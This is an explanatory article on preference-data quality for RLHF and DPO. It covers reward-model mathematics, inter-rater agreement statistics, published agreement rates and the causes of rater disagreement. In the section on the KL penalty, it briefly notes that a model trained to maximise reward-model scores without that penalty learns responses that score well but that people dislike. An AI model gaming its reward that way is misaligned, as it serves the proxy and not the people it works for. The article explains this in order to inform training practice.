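# Preference-data quality for RLHF and DPO: rater agreement, transitivity and labelling bias

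## How comparisons between responses train a model

Preference data are collected by having a person or an AI model read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train language models on these choices because much of what they want from a response, such as tact or a refusal at the right moment, is easy to recognise but hard to write as a rule that a computer could check. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative that uses the same data.

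In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by asking people to choose between clips of play. OpenAI later applied the approach to text, and its 2022 InstructGPT model established the three-stage method that ChatGPT followed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the stages. First, a base model, which has only learned to continue text from the web, trains on example answers until it responds to questions instead of continuing them. Next, a separate reward model trains on people's choices between responses and learns to give any response a single score. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the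 last stage.

In that last stage, the raters influence the language model only through the labels they gave earlier, because no human judges the responses as the model produces them. It therefore matters a good deal what those labels measure and whose preferences they record.

### From a prompt to a label

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests acknowledging the delay politely and drafts a short apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, because professors have to put up with that sort of thing.

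Both responses typically come from the model being trained or a closely related model. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A rater sees the two responses side by side and picks one, for example the more polite one. The developer marks that response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and stores both with the prompt as a preference pair. The rater may be a paid annotator, a specialist, an ordinary chatbot user or an AI model.

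Real pairs are often much closer than this one. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the two answers had nearly the same content. He also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative. One answer is labelled "chosen" even if both are wrong.

Raters could instead score each response out of five, and some datasets use such scores. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, was built by collecting scores and then pairing the top-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. But most developers train on comparisons. Their main advantage is that they don't need a common scale. A harsh rater's 3 may be a generous rater's 4, and the same rater's 4 may mean something different later in the day, but harsh and generous raters can still agree on which of two answers is better.

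Reducing each comparison to a win or loss discards information about how strongly the rater preferred one response. Many interfaces collect this information, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. Like other developers, Anthropic then reduced those ratings to wins or losses before training the reward model.

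### The reward model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

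Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the polite reply scores 2.0 and the rude one 0.6, the difference is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the polite reply should win four comparisons in five. Scores of 102.0 and 100.6 also differ by 1.4, so they give the same probability. A reward score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

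The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number after the model has read the prompt and the response. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for each pair

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above and the polite reply chosen, the loss is about 0.22. If the rater had picked the rude reply, the loss would be about 1.62, and training would adjust the model to narrow the gap between the scores or reverse it. Over a whole dataset, training reduces the total loss by teaching the reward model to give higher scores to features that chosen responses tend to share and rejected ones lack. These may include politeness and accuracy. They may also include length if raters favoured long answers, because the loss doesn't distinguish features the developer wanted from those that merely correlated with being chosen.

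In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained to maximise its scores without the penalty will learn to produce responses that score well but that people would dislike.

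### DPO and its implied reward

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, after noticing that the separate reward model is mathematically unnecessary. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact best solution. Take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The same equation, solved for the reward, gives

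r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained model's probability and π_ref the starting model's. Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

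loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] )

The implied reward of a response measures how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the starting model. It is negative if training has made the response less likely. Training widens the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, with larger adjustments for pairs in which the rejected response currently has the higher reward.

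With β = 0.1 and the same gap of 1.4, the two log-ratios must differ by 14. The log-probability of the polite reply might rise by 3 while that of the rude one falls by 11, or the polite reply might fall by 2 and the rude one by 16. Both give the same loss, which depends only on the difference. Lambert describes it as a core weakness of DPO that the probabilities of both responses tend to drop, the rejected one further, and it is not clear which responses gain the lost probability.

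The choice between RLHF and DPO matters less for the quality of labels than one might expect. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, distinguish two approximations in standard RLHF. The method converts raters' choices between two responses into scores for single responses, and it relies on the reward model to score responses unlike any that raters saw. DPO does not rely on a separate reward model, but it keeps the conversion. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

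### What the formulas take for granted

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple model of how a rater chooses. Each response has a true score, but the rater perceives that score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of each choice is given exactly by the logistic formula. A developer who trains on preference pairs in the standard way is assuming several things about the labels that may not be true.

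One assumption is that a single score can sum up each response. An answer may be kinder but less frank than another, and the formula represents only the net result. A single score also puts all responses in one order, which rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain such cycles, though their survey does not measure how common they are.

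The losses also have no term for who gave the label, so a label counts the same whichever rater gave it. A probability of 0.80 could mean that every rater would pick the polite reply four times in five, or that four raters in five always pick it and the fifth never does. With one label per pair, both cases can produce the same data and the same scores, but training overrides a minority's settled preference only in the second.

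The loss also treats each pair as independent evidence, which assumes that labelling errors are independent. Random mistakes make the scores noisier, and more data helps. But if the raters share a bias toward confident prose, more data from the same raters only strengthens that bias in the reward model. One rater's errors can also be correlated, since Lambert notes that a rater's preferences may shift over a long series of labels.

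Lastly, the developer has to assume that the question raters answer measures the quality the model should acquire. A developer who asks "Which response is better?" may want the more accurate one, while a rater short of time may choose the one that looks more thorough. Written instructions reduce this mismatch, but Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow them or their own values.

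### Reliability and validity

The reliability and validity of labels are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement, by the same rater or another, gives the same label. Validity is how well the label measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose three raters compare 100 pairs of answers to medical questions and are told to choose the more accurate answer in each pair. None of them knows enough medicine to tell, so they always pick the longer one. They agree on all 100 pairs, so kappa, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance, is 1, the maximum. If the longer answer is more accurate in 55 of the pairs, the other 45 are labelled wrongly.

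The usual checks would not catch this. Neither a majority vote among the three raters nor a fourth rater with the same habit would correct the labels. A reward model trained on the labels would learn to estimate length and so predict these raters' new labels almost perfectly, and the developer might take that accuracy as a sign of quality. The language model would then learn to write long medical answers.

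Low reliability is a problem in itself, because a rater who labels at random isn't measuring accuracy. But on a question of taste, two raters can give opposite labels without either being wrong, because each may be correctly reporting their own preference. In that case, the assumption that each response has a single score shared by all raters is false.

Lambert's rule of thumb, which roughly matches this distinction, is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from AI models have low noise and high bias. "Low bias" should be read as low relative to AI, because his chapter on preference data warns that human raters can favour flattery, long answers and particular formatting, and can judge a response by its opening.

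### Where preference data is used in 2026

Developers can now train models on some tasks without raters. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, or run code against tests, and reward the model for being right. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now accounts for much of the training for reasoning, mathematics and programming. Preference data remains important where no such check exists. DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that popularised RLVR, still had a final training stage that combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences.

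*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward directly. With a reward model, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and 61.2 after training on ordinary chat prompts. With an automatic checker (RLVR), open-ended quality stayed low whatever the prompts. Surprisingly, training on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched RLVR on mathematics and code, possibly because a strong reward model has learned something about correctness. AlpacaEval uses an AI model to judge which of two responses is better, so the open-ended scores are themselves preference measurements and may favour the same kinds of response as the reward model.

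*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a middle way, rubric-based rewards, in which an AI judge checks a response against a list of explicit criteria and a program combines the results into one score. This makes the standard visible, but the score depends heavily on the judge.

Many teams that train models on preferences no longer collect any themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model. Its developers considered three public preference datasets only as sources of prompts, and where they used HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human comparisons from Anthropic, they left its human labels out of training. Human preferences affect such a model only indirectly, through the data used to train the existing reward model.

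Outsiders can examine only a small part of this data. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is among the largest recent public collections of human comparisons, and the version used in *RRC* (2026), a study of reward models, has 40,500 labelled examples. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown, and companies tend to regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

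The leading developers' own documents give little detail about training data. The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 describes their training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic has also published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5. Most of the detailed evidence on how raters behave therefore comes from public datasets and academic experiments. Few people outside the companies that develop the most widely used models can tell whether the same faults occur at the same rates in those models' data.

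## How agreement between raters is measured

Papers that release preference data usually report how much the raters agreed, but they do not all use the same statistic. The same labels can make the raters look consistent or careless, depending on which statistic the researchers chose and how they handled ties.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, A, is the share of items that two raters labelled the same way. With more than two raters, researchers average it over every pair of raters who labelled the same item. Some of this agreement is luck, because two people who toss coins to choose between two responses will agree half the time.

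Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for the luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here C is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels without looking at the items, but used each label as often as they actually did. If one rater picks the first response 60% of the time and the other 55%, C is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51.

When raters must pick one of two responses, and the responses appear in random order, each position should win about half the time. C is then 0.5, and the formula becomes

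κ = 2A − 1

so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Published figures fit this closely. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.428, which is exactly 2 × 0.714 − 1. For choices of this kind, kappa adds nothing that the raw percentage does not already contain.

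Kappa becomes more informative, but harder to interpret, when one label is much more common than the other. For one question in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether messages that AI agents had drafted from private information left out something relevant. Raters agreed on 75.8% of messages, yet kappa was only 0.120. They had marked omissions in just 16.5% of messages, and two people applying that label at random at the same rate would agree 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this base rate. But it also reflects a weakness in the labels, because these figures imply that when one rater marked an omission, another did so only about a quarter of the time.

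Kappa can be 0 even when raters agree almost completely. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0 because a rater who accepted every pair without looking would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. With only one rejection, neither figure shows whether the annotators were careful or could recognise a bad pair.

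### Graded choices and many raters

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked raters how much better one response was, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Plain kappa would treat −3 against +3 as no worse a disagreement than +2 against +3. Quadratic-weighted kappa compares squared distances instead:

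weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance between the two raters' labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

A gap of six points therefore counts 36 times as much as a gap of one. This weighting suits a question about strength of preference, but it is less suitable for training if the developer will keep only the winner. It treats scores of −1 and +1 as being as far apart as +1 and +3, although only the first two raters disagree about which response is better.

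Krippendorff's alpha is more general:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between labels given to the same item with the disagreement expected between labels drawn from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha can handle both unordered and graded labels. It also works with any number of raters, even if each of them labelled only some of the items, which makes it a natural choice for large annotation projects. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead used weighted Cohen's kappa because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same items, a situation that alpha can also handle.

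The choice of statistic can change the measured agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Their agreement was 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.59 by alpha with the labels treated as ordered.

### What happens to ties

The treatment of ties often affects measured agreement more than the choice of statistic. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports agreement with and without ties for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers to these questions. On the first turn, they agreed with each other 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option, and 81% when the researchers dropped ties, which removed a third of the comparisons. The difference remains after correcting for chance. If chance agreement is one in three with ties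 and one in two without them, the figures become about 0.45 and 0.62.

The same pattern appears in recent data. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers, and their alpha was 0.47 with ties included. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both raters picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

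Forcing raters to choose, as Wang and colleagues did to discourage fence-sitting, can lower measured agreement even when the raters' judgement is the same. Suppose that 30 pairs in 100 are toss-ups and that raters agree on 90% of the other 70. If they must choose, they will agree on about half of the toss-ups, and overall agreement is 78%. If they can mark the toss-ups as ties and the researcher then drops them, agreement is 90%.

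### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement shows how often each rater is right. Suppose that every pair has one truly better response, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that raters do better than chance, gives

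p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, p is about 0.84, so each rater is wrong on about 16% of pairs. The raters disagree on a larger share, 27%, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

Researchers sometimes confuse the rate at which raters disagree with the rate at which labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists 19–37% of human labels on MT-Bench as noise. Those numbers match how often two MT-Bench raters disagreed, which was 19% excluding ties and 37% including them. On the assumptions above, 19% disagreement means that about 11% of labels are wrong. The 37% cannot be converted this way because it includes cases where one rater called a tie.

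OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) provides data for a rough check of the formula. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was right on 83% of pairs. A majority of three labelers should then be right 92% of the time. The labelers also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the formula predicts that taking a majority of three would raise this to 78%, compared with the actual figure of 77%.

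### Scoring a reward model against human labels

Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that a human chose. If the model is right on a share m of pairs, and its mistakes are independent of the rater's, then

measured accuracy = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

If human labels are correct 84% of the time (p = 0.84), a perfect reward model would score only 84%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the human was wrong. A model that scores 73% is about as accurate as one human rater. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which those labelers agreed with each other.

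A model can therefore score higher than the rate at which human raters agree with each other. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound, and conclude that their best model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But the formula implies that each expert was right on 83% of pairs. The test labels were majority votes, which would be right about 92% of the time with three experts, so a perfect model could score about 92%.

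That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, the experts might always agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement would again be 71.4%, and so would the best possible score, since no model can predict a random choice better than half the time. So 71.4% is the lowest possible ceiling if raters label independently. The ceiling is probably between 71% and 92%, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

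### When the derivation fails

The accuracy calculation is misleading if raters want different things. In the earlier case, four raters in five always pick the polite reply and the fifth never does. Two raters drawn at random will agree 68% of the time, and the formula will give each an accuracy of 80%, even though nobody has made a mistake. The check on the summarization data cannot rule this out, because a majority vote removes minority preferences just as it removes errors. When raters' preferences differ, p is only the chance that a rater picks the response that most raters would pick.

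Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements between raters in two preference datasets.

A shared bias, by contrast, makes the formula overestimate accuracy. The three raters in the earlier medical example always picked the longer answer, so the formula would put their accuracy at 100%, even though they were right on only 55% of pairs.

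### Published agreement rates

The table below gives agreement rates from ten datasets and studies. It includes Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and NVIDIA's most recent large collection, gathered from more than 6,400 annotators and described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The rows from 2020 to 2023 are of historical interest, since the raters compared responses from models far weaker than today's.

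| Data | Task | Raters | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2020 (historical) | Summaries of Reddit posts | Paid labelers with each other | Indifferent cases excluded | 72% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless, 2022 (historical) | More helpful or more harmful reply | Researchers with crowdworkers, about 320 samples | No tie option; weakest preferences left out of the dataset | About 63% |
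| InstructGPT, 2022 (historical) | Ranking 4 to 9 replies | Labelers who made the training data; a separate group | No rule given with the figures | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| MT-Bench, 2023 (historical) | Answers to test questions, first turn | Mostly graduate students | Included; dropped | 63%; 81% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | General chat | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | No tie option | Weighted κ 0.489 raw; 0.878 filtered |
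| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Chat, science, code, 13 languages | 3 to 5 annotators per pair, many of them specialists | No tie option | Weighted κ 0.890 filtered |
| MultiPref, 2025 analysis | General chat | 4 annotators per pair | Included | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| Research reports, 2026 | Long reports on open questions | At least 3 experts per pair, from a pool of 16 | No tie option | 71.4%; κ 0.428 |
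| PrivacyAlign, 2026 | Messages drafted by AI agents | Online participants | Included | 78.1%; κ 0.606 |
| Diffusion judges, 2026 | Answers from six models | 5 annotators, after excluding a sixth | Included | α 0.47 |

Ranking these datasets by agreement would be wrong, even after converting every figure to the same statistic, partly because some pairs are easier to judge than others. In the summarization work, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Researchers also choose which pairs the raters see. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which makes agreement harder. Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs on which most of their AI judges had already agreed, which probably makes it easier.

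Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

The very high HelpSteer figures mostly reflect filtering. Wang and colleagues started with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and removing pairs where those three differed by more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The newer HelpSteer3 figure was calculated after the same kind of filtering, but still includes pairs with a zero average. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the individual helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA had filtered out, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389.

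Keeping only the labels that agree can produce high agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will make the same choice. Keeping three matching labels for every pair then gives a kappa of 1. Filtering may still make the labels better for training, but the kappa calculated afterwards is not evidence that the raters were reliable.

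### Why a fixed kappa target has no general basis

A company that requires a minimum kappa from its label vendor may not get more careful raters, because the vendor could meet the target by choosing easy pairs, dropping ties or discarding dissenting labels. The target may also be unrealistic. With two options in random order, a kappa of 0.8 means 90% agreement, and none of the unfiltered percentages in the table reaches that. Terms like "moderate" and "substantial" agreement do not justify a target, because they come from a general-purpose scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977.

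Some projects should not aim for high agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. They were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value. Low agreement in such data may accurately reflect disagreement in the population.

Even where developers want a shared standard, removing the raters who agree least may not help. Stiennon and colleagues found that it did not improve their reward model. A kappa target is easier to defend when it is set for a specific task and uses the same kind of pairs, question and treatment of ties as an earlier measurement. A fall in kappa would then at least be a reason to look for a cause.

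### Rating responses singly or in pairs

Developers often assume that raters agree more when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), presented at the CoMeDi workshop on annotation disagreement, tested this directly. It used 720 items from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, each with two responses to the same conversation. Thirty-three graduate students labelled the items in both formats at different times, with two students per item. In one format they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response, or neither, and said how much better it was. They were asked to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

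To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each student's two scores into a preference for the higher-scoring response.

| Measure of agreement between two students | Separate scores | Paired choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |

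Neither format is clearly better. Pairs come out ahead if a tie against a winner counts as a disagreement, and behind if it doesn't.

The two formats also gave different labels. A student's scores implied the same preference as that student's own paired choice only 60% of the time, and the items on which students strongly disagreed were mostly different in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. Pooling all four labels for each item raised alpha only from 0.44, for the paired labels alone, to 0.45.

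In HelpSteer2, the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the paired preference, compared with 0.55 in the student experiment. But the annotators scored both responses and chose between them in the same task, and Wang and colleagues averaged the labels of several annotators after removing outliers. Both practices are likely to raise the correlation.

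No student in the experiment repeated a task in the same format, so some of the 40% mismatch between a student's scores and choices may come from students who would have changed their answers anyway, and some from the change of format.

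## Why raters disagree on subjective criteria

An agreement rate shows how often raters differ but not why. The right response depends on the reason, since a careless rater needs checking but one who sincerely prefers short answers does not.

### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can disagree about how long an answer should be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues give an example from MultiPref, a public dataset of general chat, in which two answers address whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One discusses factors such as style in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

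The raters may have disagreed for several reasons. One may have made a mistake, perhaps by skimming the long answer. The prompt doesn't say who the necklace is for or how much advice the user wants, so the raters may have made different assumptions. They may also have read the criterion differently, with one taking "better" to mean more informative and another taking it to mean easier to act on. Or they may have understood the prompt and the criterion in the same way but had different tastes. On a prompt about abortion or religion, they might have disagreed because they had different values.

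In principle, a researcher could tell these causes of disagreement apart. A rater who made a mistake will often correct it on a second look. If the prompt is the problem, adding a sentence about what the user wants should increase agreement. If the criterion is the problem, a clearer definition should increase agreement with the prompt unchanged. A difference of taste should remain after a second look and both clarifications, and reappear when the same rater judges other prompts. Most published evidence is less direct, because researchers either read the responses and infer a cause or compare the labels of different groups of people.

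### How often preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

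A pair counted as "diverging" if its raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them expressed more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | about 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

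These rates alone do not show that raters want different things, because rater error also causes disagreement. Suppose every pair had one right answer and each rater independently got it wrong 12% of the time. Four raters would then fail to be unanimous on about 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴), close to the MultiPref figure. Three raters would fail on about 32%, so some of the gap between the datasets may come from the number of raters. This calculation ignores ties and strength of preference. Distinguishing error from differing preferences requires examining the pairs themselves.

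### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | What the raters disagreed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Two valid interpretations of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
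| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | One response answers and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or faulty output in a response | 14% | 24% |

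The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. For example, a long answer with headings may differ from the other answer in both verbosity and format. Safety refusals appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

A clear example of underspecification is a HelpSteer2 prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request.

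To check the categories, three of the researchers each coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. So the coding is usable but far from exact. The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so errors may not be more common in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref.

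The coding by Zhang and colleagues establishes that most diverging pairs gave raters something reasonable to disagree about. This is somewhat weaker than their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual predilections and not from annotator errors. Their "errors" category covers only errors in the responses, which a rater might miss or consider unimportant. If a rater clicked the wrong button or stopped reading halfway, the coding could not detect it from the text. The researchers also inferred each cause from the responses, so a pair with one long and one short answer may look like a dispute about length even if a rater objected to something else.

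The categories also don't match the four sources exactly. Disagreement about complexity can come from missing information about the user as well as from taste. In one example, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wants an explanation. The best level of detail depends on how much physics the user knows, which raters can only partly infer from the prompt. No category covers raters who interpret the criterion differently, although that could cause many of the disputes about style.

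### What raters take "helpful" to mean

Many annotation projects ask raters to judge helpfulness but barely define it. The guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023), from which NVIDIA derived those for HelpSteer2, define it circularly as how "useful and helpful" the overall response is. In one test prompt from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a user says they are procrastinating and asks to chat. An informative reply might explain why people procrastinate, a supportive one might keep the user company, and an actionable one might suggest a first step. A rater could reasonably call any of them the most helpful.

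In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness scores. The guidelines define a correct response as both free of mistakes and complete, so it is not surprising that raters also found such responses helpful. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was only 0.06, but individual raters may still have cared about length. Preferences for long and short answers can cancel out in a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was a factor in 44% of the diverging pairs from the same dataset.

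Different groups of raters seem to reward different things. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that uses a few recurring features to describe how two responses differ, and had a language model name each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

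On Reddit, responses that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance won 10 percentage points more often, but in the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset won 17 points more often. The conflict was sharper over refusals. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, while in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points.

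These figures can't show that people understood "helpful" differently, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. Anthropic asked some of its raters to look specifically for harmful replies, while LMArena gave its visitors no such task. Whatever the cause, a developer who mixes these datasets combines labels that reward opposite behaviour, and the labels don't record which question the rater was answering.

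### Do subjective criteria always agree less?

In HelpSteer2, the same raters scored every response on five criteria, which allows a direct comparison between criteria. The kappas below are quadratic-weighted. The last column gives the standard deviation of the published scores, which run from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | κ at first | κ after improvements | κ after final filtering | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
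| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

Rater agreement doesn't follow any obvious scale from objective to subjective. Raters agreed on helpfulness, which has the vaguest definition, almost as much as on correctness. They initially agreed least on coherence, although whether a text contradicts itself seems like a fairly factual question.

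Coherence suffers from a lack of variety. The average response scored 3.64 out of 4, so raters had few incoherent responses on which to agree. A narrow range of scores pushes kappa down, much as a rare label does. The squared difference expected by chance is about twice the variance of the scores, so the typical gap between two raters is roughly

√[(1 − κ) × 2 × (standard deviation)²]

After filtering, the estimated gap between raters is about 0.7 points for coherence and 0.8 for correctness. If the published scores are averages over raters, the gap is closer to 0.9 for both, because averaging would hide some of the spread. Either way, raters differed about as much on correctness as on coherence, although the kappa for correctness was nearly twice as high.

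The figures don't show how much of the improvement between the first two columns came from clearer instructions, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that raters had been reading the criteria differently. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But they also filtered out discordant labels, and their vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others.

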